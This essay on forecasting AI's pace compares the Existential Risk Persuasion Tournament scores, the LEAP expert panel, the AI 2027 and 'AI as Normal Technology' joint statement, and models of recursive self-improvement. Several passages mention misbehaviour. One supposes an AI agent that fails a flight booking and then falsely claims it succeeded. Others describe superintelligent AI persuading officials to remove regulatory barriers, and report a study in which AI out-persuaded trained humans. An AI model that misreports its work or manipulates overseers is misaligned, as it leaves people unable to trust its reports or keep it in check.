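The seven milestones tested timing, Marcus and Brundage's tasks test timing and reliability, and Caplan's wagers test whether a catastrophe comes by a certain date. Someone could win any of them without being right about how abruptly AI will change things. Another of Caplan's bets is closer to the long-run dispute. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan predicts that AI, like electricity, will take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, wins $5,000 if world output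 changes dramatically by the end of 2044. That would be strong evidence against Caplan's view, but Karnofsky would win whether the change came after 15 years of visible acceleration or all at once.

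## Scoring forecasters on near-term questions to decide whom to trust on the long run

A bet or a crux requires a near-term question on which the rival views of AI differ. Without one, we can still test the views indirectly by scoring the people on each side on questions that have already resolved, and giving the more accurate side more weight on questions that have not. Similarly, a patient who can't judge a surgeon's plan for an unfamiliar operation can still ask how the surgeon's earlier operations went.

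*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends this approach for AI. It proposes frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. The organisers would track which kinds of forecaster do best and use the results to weight longer-range forecasts. This works only if one side is measurably more accurate over a few years, and if whatever made it more accurate also helps with forecasts about 2050 or 2100.

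### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute made the largest attempt to collect the necessary forecasts. From June to October 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members debated and forecast again.

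The Institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, and for arguments that persuaded others. It could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes, so on questions about later dates it rewarded the participants who best predicted the other participants' answers.

The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the tournament, extinction meant reducing the population below 5,000. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that few people changed their minds during four months of paid argument.

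They disagreed much less about the near future. The Institute compared the participants most and least worried about AI and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a similar finding, that experts and superforecasters hardly differed in their forecasts of AI's 2030 scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

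In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a psychological explanation for why the people most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and done so more freely when the risk of an embarrassing result was further off. But Yudkowsky's view also combines ordinary forecasts for the next few years with extreme ones for later, because he expects the trends to break, so the pattern alone can't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a good score on the ordinary forecasts would be weak evidence for the extreme ones.

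The dispute was also not mainly about when AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, some participants estimated the risk again, this time assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median of about 20 AI experts rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. People could learn a lot about the timing of AGI from near-term questions about AI capabilities, and most of this gap could still remain.

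Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought the format was partly to blame. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, including how suddenly AI would go from human level to far beyond it, but the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions and asked each participant to work on at least 15.

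### The first 38 results

The Institute published its first scores in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Institute counts 172 questions in total, presumably because it treats each date in the original 59 questions as a separate question.

Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. Likelihood ratios above 1 favour the experts.

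| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On the Olympiad, the experts had been about as doubtful as Christiano, who gave 8%, and the superforecasters much more so.

Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour. That calculation assumes the results are independent, but all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they count as one piece of evidence, the factor is only two to four.

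These ratios can be consistent with the earlier finding that the groups agreed about benchmarks, partly because that finding concerned 2030. Forecasters who agree about the most likely result can also disagree a lot about the chance of a surprising one, and the results on AI were surprising. Suppose both groups had expected a score of 60, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the superforecasters and 15 for the experts. The superforecasters would then have given a score of 80 or more a 2% chance, and the experts would have given it a 9% chance.

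Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The results on climate technology help explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters came closer in both cases because they expected less progress, but the same caution made them less accurate about AI. The overall ranking therefore depended partly on how many questions the organisers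 asked about each technology.

Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The no-change rule's good score is no reason to trust it about AI in 2100. That score shows that a forecaster can do well on such questions without knowing anything about how a large change would begin.

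The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views of the long run. Every correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Trusting the most accurate participants would therefore not have favored any particular view about AI extinction.

### How much a short record can show

Thirty-eight questions contain less information than their number suggests. If forecasters' errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the questions are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

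effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the 38 questions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they provide about as much evidence as 4.5 independent questions. Nobody has published the actual correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero, since several questions tracked the same technology. A few lucky or unlucky years for that technology could decide which group looks more accurate.

The same problem makes the lack of a correlation between accuracy and long-run views less conclusive. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose forecasting skill had a true correlation of 0.25 with views on AI risk, and a score based on 38 questions had a correlation of 0.5 with skill. The expected correlation between scores and views would then be 0.125, which would usually not be statistically significant. The study's results are evidence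 against a strong link between accuracy and views on risk, but a weak one remains possible.

The groups were also poor stand-ins for the two long-run views, so even a clear win for the experts would not have shown that people who expect a fast takeoff are better forecasters. The Institute sorted people by profession and forecasting record, and each group included both people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out, according to a comment under the Institute's 2023 announcement, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. McCluskey said he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

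An earlier contest gives some evidence on whether specialists forecast AI better. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus gave the most reliable probabilities. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. In both accounts, progress beat most people's expectations, which supports earlier dates for powerful AI more clearly than it supports trusting either group.

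Choosing forecasters by a different record can also give a different answer. A commenter under the Institute's 2023 announcement pointed out that some of the top performers in Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contests, including Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. As the commenter admitted, these are only a few cases, and many of the people involved belong to the same community. But a reader who defers to superforecasters because of their record would have to explain why these contest results should count for less.

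### The expert panel

More questions would reduce the role of luck. On 10 November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people repeatedly about AI. Most of its questions have definite outcomes, but the one that drew the most detailed criticism asked panellists to compare three scenarios for the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday. Robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than people and with occasional help. AI rarely solves difficult scientific problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into weeks or days, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. A moderate scenario falls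 between them. The Institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

One critic objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress, which left no suitable option for someone who expected less. A member of the research team replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" included anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is reasonable, but it means that someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects useful household robots may choose the same answer, in which case their answers won't show which of them was right.

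The critic also found that the Institute had wrongly reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one when looking back at the end of 2030. One panellist might be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", while another saw a 23% chance that everyone would. Both could answer 23%, although they expected very different futures. The Institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report in December 2025.

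A panel vote in 2030 will settle the question, so a good score will partly reflect skill at predicting colleagues' opinions. In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This may be weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters owed their advantage in this exercise to predicting other superforecasters, whose habits they may have known better.

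The scenarios would also do little to test Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because panellists had to consider what AI could do, regardless of whether anyone had adopted it. If the rapid scenario came true, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that its economic effects would take decades.

### From three years to eighty

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified them and co-wrote the tournament paper, has doubted that forecasts much further ahead are useful.

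Long-run risk also involves much smaller probabilities than most near-term questions. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but a good record on events with a 20% or 60% chance doesn't show that someone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk. Human survival until 2100 wouldn't settle which figure was better either, because it would multiply the odds in favour of the lower one by only about 1.03.

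Even if skill does carry over, a small difference in accuracy justifies only a small difference in trust. If short-run and long-run accuracy had a correlation of 0.3, a group that was 0.18 standard deviations better in the short run would be expected to be about 0.05 better in the long run. This is too little to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of eight. The Institute had reached a similar conclusion by a different method in a 2023 study that brought together people worried about an AI catastrophe and people sceptical of one. Its research director told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the best near-term question was expected to close about one point of a 25-point gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk.

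Scoring forecasters is still worthwhile. It can identify people who should get little weight, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. It also helps assess the parts of a long-run forecast that depend on the same assumptions as the short-run ones. The superforecasters had expected AI to pass a demanding Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, in 2060, and the experts in 2045. People who gave Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2% chance should now doubt their later dates for other achievements too. Their opinion that humans could survive a misaligned AI rests on different assumptions, and the benchmarks did not test it.

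Without such records, people will still defer to forecasters, but on weaker grounds. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%. After reading the tournament's results in 2023, he reluctantly lowered it to between 20% and 25%, although the sceptical arguments that McCluskey reported had not convinced him. He was giving weight to the participants' general record, because hardly any of their forecasts about AI had resolved. The 2025 scores give him a reason to put less weight on the superforecasters' opinions about the pace of AI, but almost no reason to prefer the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction.

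The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does say so, the odds will move towards the experts by a factor of nine, and if he doesn't, towards the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.1. Other questions, on employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy, bear more directly on the dispute about how quickly AI spreads. The Institute also plans to check whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 are still the most accurate over five to eight years. That would be the first direct measurement of how well forecasting skill lasts in this group, although the questions about 2100 would still be 70 years from resolving.

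## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: a search for disagreement that failed

In 2025 people from opposite sides of the debate about AI met to find near-term predictions that would divide them, but instead published a list of forecasts they shared. One side had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Kokotajlo and two other AI forecasters, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, helped write it. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side, published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*, in April 2025, and readers soon treated the two as rivals.

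### Where each side puts the bottleneck

The AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen belong, expects a self-improvement loop to start two to ten years after 2025, according to its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects the loop to begin inside the AI companies, which face little regulation and are already skilled at using AI. These companies can use each new model to help develop the next almost immediately, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms hardly matters at this stage. A company that has superintelligence can then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

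In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own technical design. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of delaying an upgrade, and better software alone would not fix this.

The two sides draw different conclusions from the same cases. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to the slow development of self-driving cars, but the AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that the cars took decades because AI needs much more data than people do, and it sees no reason to expect that difference to last.

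The two sides even disagree about how far AI has already spread. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Both figures could be right, since a doctor might occasionally check a treatment plan with ChatGPT but never ask it about a diagnosis. A bet on next year's numbers would need very careful wording, since the two sides don't agree on what today's numbers mean.

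Neither side expects a break in the curve of AI progress, but they disagree about how steep the curve will become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would gradually take over more of AI research, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no such moment, though it compared its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no breaks.

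### The workshop

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop in July 2025 on the automation of AI research. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Over two days they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

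CSET published its report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the following January. The report describes two groups among participants with strong views. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation works, and the report describes four.

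| Model | As AI takes over research tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, from perhaps 20% more output to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as much | AI becomes far more capable than people, who drop out of the research |
| Multiplier, fizzle | Automation continues, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding | Capabilities level off early |
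| Amdahl's law | Some kinds of work resist automation | The slowest work sets the pace, and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

Amdahl's law comes from computer science. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

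speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times faster. When that share is 20%, research as a whole goes only 1.2 times faster. When it is 80%, research goes 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times faster. Someone who believes in an explosion and someone who believes in a lasting bottleneck can therefore both expect a boost of about 20% at first. They disagree about whether the last 20% of the work will ever be automated, and early measurements provide little evidence about that.

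Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to settle the matter in advance with evidence, because each group can explain away a surprise. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and thought the models would catch up once the tools improved. Similarly, when AI automates more research tasks, people who expect slow progress can say that these were the easiest tasks to specify and check.

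This is a real obstacle, but such explanations can be tested. Anyone who blames the tools should be able to predict how long the models will take to use a computer well once the tools improve. Those who think AI has succeeded only at easy tasks can name some hard ones before AI attempts them.

### The joint statement

Carlini then brought the two sides together and drafted a statement, which they published in *Asterisk* in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its forecasts depend on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well as they can, and faster and more cheaply.

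Both sides agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because some other part will hold it back. Industries will hand tasks to AI gradually, as they come to trust it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last stretch of development takes a long time.

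Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in return that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI must develop through use in the world, which takes time. Their concession is the clearest condition they have offered for refuting their view, but it may be difficult to apply. They consider strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, so they could deny that a system which had only shown its abilities inside a company was strong AGI.

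The two sides also agreed about several more specific matters:

- By 2027 or 2028, it is possible that a single AI system will outscore the best humans on every benchmark mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on the ARC-AGI tests too.
- At the end of 2029, they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
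- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Early that year the world will look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

The flight example is about rare but spectacular failures. A human travel agent may choose a departure time that the customer dislikes, but won't accidentally book a flight to London. An AI might get lost navigating the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect developers to fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

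The two sides share a forecast about benchmarks but disagree about what benchmarks measure. Narayanan and Kapoor are as sceptical of coding benchmarks as they are of exam results, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The AI 2027 team accepts that scores overstate usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller. They consider some benchmarks important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

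Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely agreed about 2029. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published *AI 2027*. Even at publication, the scenario ran faster than any of them thought most likely. They attributed the shift of two to four years to events since April and to improvements in their forecasting model.

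Much of this agreement comes from cautious wording. A forecast that something is "possible" by 2028, or that nobody would be very surprised by it, can't be proved wrong. Agreeing that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029 also leaves room for very different probabilities. Suppose Kokotajlo gave it a 40% chance of arriving by then and Narayanan gave it 1%. The odds would shift towards Narayanan's view by a factor of 1.65 if it did not arrive, and towards Kokotajlo's by a factor of 40 if it did. Both men could sign the statement despite a near-term disagreement large enough to bet on. The statement gives medians for one side and no probabilities for the other, so readers can't tell how large the disagreement was.

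### The shared forecasts after a year

The forecast about benchmarks is well on its way to coming true. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the newest ARC-AGI test in the standard set-up, and 99.9% with software that OpenAI designed to help it manage long contexts. Both sides expected scores like these, so the results don't favour either view.

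The joint statement also expects that, before strong AGI, AI will work mostly as a tool and be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. That expectation is now in some doubt. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing in AI as Normal Technology, which expects slower change than AI 2027, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

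The forecast about science may have failed more than two years early, depending on what counts as science. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to many open problems in mathematics, including 90 of the top 500. Its model used an average of three hours of computing per problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the results come with computer-checkable Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is correct, a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

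If most of the proofs survive checking, AI can already produce new mathematical knowledge. It is less clear whether it "independently" discovers "new science", because mathematicians had already stated these problems and can check an answer without running an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they would expect AI to excel in this kind of field, and that drug trials still take years. But if the forecast was wrong, that counts somewhat more against them than against their opponents, who had endorsed it with less confidence.

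The economy has behaved as both sides expected. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. In November the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, said that only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI and that spending was very low. Programming has changed most. Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and that these companies release software moderately faster but still need engineers. He says it is still unclear whether users are better off.

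This matches the joint statement's prediction that people will move on to other tasks, and it doesn't favor either view. A faster pace of AI research would be more informative. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Kokotajlo's own record suggests that AI's abilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, eerily accurate. But they say that those about social effects did not, overall, even get the direction right, as Kokotajlo conceded. This is a reason to ask more questions about effects, where forecasters have more room to disagree, but the two sides expect similar effects until strong AGI arrives.

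### Why a new model should not change minds

Many readers have looked for a compromise between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this is harder than it looks, because the two texts explain differently how technology causes social change. Someone who combines the rapid self-improvement of *AI 2027* with the slow adoption of *AI as Normal Technology* may end up with contradictory beliefs. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

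"AI as Normal Technology" drew a surge of interest after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, found this strange because their argument is about how slowly AI spreads, not how fast it improves. They thought it was more relevant that GPT-5 chose automatically when to use a slower "thinking" model. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used such models on any given day, nearly a year after OpenAI first released them.

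This argument is consistent, but it means that most of the events people follow in AI can't serve as tests. It also depends on the size of the improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed that strong AGI within a decade would refute their view, and each new model is at least weak evidence about whether that is coming. A model that learned unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person does should therefore make them less confident, even before it affected the economy.

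When people from the AI 2027 side asked what the world would look like in 2027, the AI as Normal Technology side answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. They declined to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasts make sense only within their opponents' view. They stress that people and institutions can still choose between very different futures. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get them to commit to any probability of transformative AI by any date. It guessed from their analogy with industrialisation and electricity that they were thinking of something 50 to 100 years away.

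In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) is more specific than before about what could go wrong with his view. He says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Two months later, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its model Claude leads. Narayanan responded that even if AI did every task people can specify, people would still do the essential, hard-to-formalise work between those tasks. He predicted that automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not lead to any kind of discontinuity.

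That prediction comes closer to dividing the two sides than anything in their joint statement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If a company reached that point, two more years of steady progress would be strong evidence against their theory, while a sudden tenfold speedup would be strong evidence against Narayanan's. The two sides would still have to agree on when full automation had happened, because Narayanan distinguishes automating every task from automating the whole process, and his opponents could say that the acceleration requires automating the whole process.

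### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor did make two predictions that their opponents reject. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

AI as Normal Technology argues that computers have less room to outperform people at forecasting than at chess, where they win by calculating far more than any person can. Chance plays a large part in deciding elections, so even the best possible forecaster will make errors. The paper suggests that well-trained teams are already close to the limit of accuracy, although better polling and training could still move that limit.

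The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting ability has a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. It argues that people would have placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010 and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who learns that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concludes that this must be the speed of light. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their opponents had misread them as talking about biology. They think human ability comes mostly from tools and knowledge, which keep improving, so progress in AI can improve the performance of both humans and AI.

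That reply makes the prediction hard to judge. If the human team may use the latest AI, it can copy the AI's forecasts, and the AI can hardly ever win by much. The words "simple automated tools" seem to rule this out, but the prediction doesn't define them.

Forecasting is also a weak test of the larger dispute. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may not be much room for improvement. A small advantage is hard to detect too. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best possible estimate is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, her expected score is

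p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose the best estimate for a question is 70%. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% would score 0.22. Chance affects the scores so much that it would take about 340 independent questions like this for the perfect forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error.

In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on current events. This is evidence that AI can compete with good human forecasters. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because one tournament has too few questions to establish a meaningful lead, and many of the questions are not about geopolitics. Beating individuals is also easier than beating a team, since combined forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones, as they were in the 2022 tournament. A proper test would put the AI against trained teams on several hundred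 geopolitical questions, with the required margin agreed in advance.

The evidence on persuasion is much worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Debaters and canvassers are trained humans, donating is an action, and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful.

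The remaining condition is that people must act against their own self-interest. A donor gives up money, but may be glad to have supported a good cause. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that persuading someone to do something generous is different from persuading them to do something harmful. So the prediction could still be right as written, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. They had argued that human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible, but if AI can raise nearly three times as much as professionals, that was not true for donations. An experiment could match the prediction's terms more closely. Researchers would pay participants, have AI and human persuaders try to talk them into giving up some of the money for nothing, and pay it back afterwards.

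Persuasion matters more to the long-run dispute than forecasting. In the AI Futures Project's account, AI eventually overcomes regulation and other external barriers partly by influencing the people who maintain them. If AI were no better at this than a good lobbyist, the barriers would be more likely to hold. But persuading people in an experiment doesn't show that AI can change how institutions behave. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, and that this had not happened.

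### Measurements since the joint statement

The joint statement ended with both sides promising to keep working on metrics to tell their predicted futures apart. The main project to appear since then is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which came from Narayanan and Kapoor's side. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The paper's 18 authors include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who both worked on the CSET report, but nobody from *AI 2027*.

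CRUX gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks, and researchers then study in detail how the agents behaved. In its first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks favour tasks that are precisely specified and easy to grade automatically, so they can make AI look more useful than it is. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* explains that they can also make AI look less useful, for example when an agent that could do the task gets stuck on a CAPTCHA.

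This addresses the two sides' disagreement about how far benchmark scores exceed real usefulness. But each trial covers only a few cases, and its result will do little to separate the views unless both sides say beforehand how likely they think the agent is to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field. If the field then changed little for several years, that would support their claim that barriers other than capability matter more, while immediate change would count against it.

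Narayanan and Kapoor have also joined several efforts to find cruxes and agree on indicators, and thanked the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which Newman co-founded, for its work on this. Newman also helped to organise or write up the CSET workshop. The workshop's report proposes indicators of how far AI has automated AI research, and suggests checking whether AI also learns new tasks from less data as that automation increases.

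A reader of the joint statement proposed a similar crux in the comments. He asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to handle complex travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If AI can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, companies could automate their own research and then quickly apply the resulting systems to other industries. If it needs thousands for each job, Toner and colleagues expect a lag between automated research and large effects elsewhere, which could give governments time to respond. Researchers could measure the number of examples required well before anyone builds strong AGI, perhaps by years, although the joint statement doesn't give the number either side expects.

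## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Knowing how much AI speeds up AI research would inform both sides. *AI 2027* depends on recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that it would make their view more likely to fail. This feedback loop would start inside a few companies, so researchers might be able to measure it before the two sides' forecasts for jobs and economic growth diverge.

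A fast takeoff needs a feedback loop strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if nobody adds more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Showing that AI contributes to AI research is not enough to establish it, because most technologies help to improve themselves, as computers do when engineers use them to design new ones.

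### How a feedback loop compounds or fades

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general. Applied to AI, it concerns software efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ / (efficiency)^β

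A larger λ means extra effort helps more, and a larger β means new ideas more quickly become harder to find. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the return to research. In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*.

Suppose AI does all the research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, the extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and the next doubling of efficiency takes less time. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

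Fully automating AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably produce one, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it may not if ideas become harder to find.

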